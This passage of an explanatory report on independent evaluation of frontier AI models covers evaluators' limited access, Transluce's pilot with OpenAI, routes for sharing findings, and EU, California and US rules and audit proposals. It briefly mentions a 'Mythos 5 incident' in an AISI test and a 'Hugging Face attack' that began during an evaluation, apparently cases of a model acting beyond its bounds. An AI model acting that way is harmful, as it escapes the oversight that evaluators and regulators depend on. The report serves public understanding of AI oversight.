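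An evaluator also cannot judge the importance of files it never saw. As a partial remedy, Transluce will publish what further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will then know about some of the evidence Transluce could not get, but not about evidence it didn't know to request.

### Who else can see the findings

Findings withheld from the public may still reach people who can act on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee may be able to change what OpenAI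 does, but it is part of the organisation under review.

Evaluators have fewer ways to share findings with one another. AISI is sharing transcripts of the Mythos 5 incident with METR, but that incident happened in AISI's own test. An evaluator that works from a developer's files may need the developer's consent to share its findings, and strict internal secrecy like METR's makes informal comparison even harder. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks companies to let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees.

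### What the rules require

In the EU, the AI Act and its Code of Practice require developers of the highest-risk general-purpose models to run rigorous, state-of-the-art evaluations. According to Apollo Research, the Code says a developer's own evaluators should have access to the chain of thought and, where appropriate, to activations. The Code is vaguer about outside evaluators, and Apollo wants official guidelines to state what access they should get.

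California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger this requirement, because it began during an evaluation. Some US federal bills would require audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

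The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed in September, lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The one-page document does not specify how evaluators should do their work, according to Reuters. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its pilots support its commitments under the accord. The accord sets no standard for access or publication, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether a six-week pilot is enough.

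Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want rules against companies shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. An evaluator would then have to answer to someone other than the developer that gave it access.
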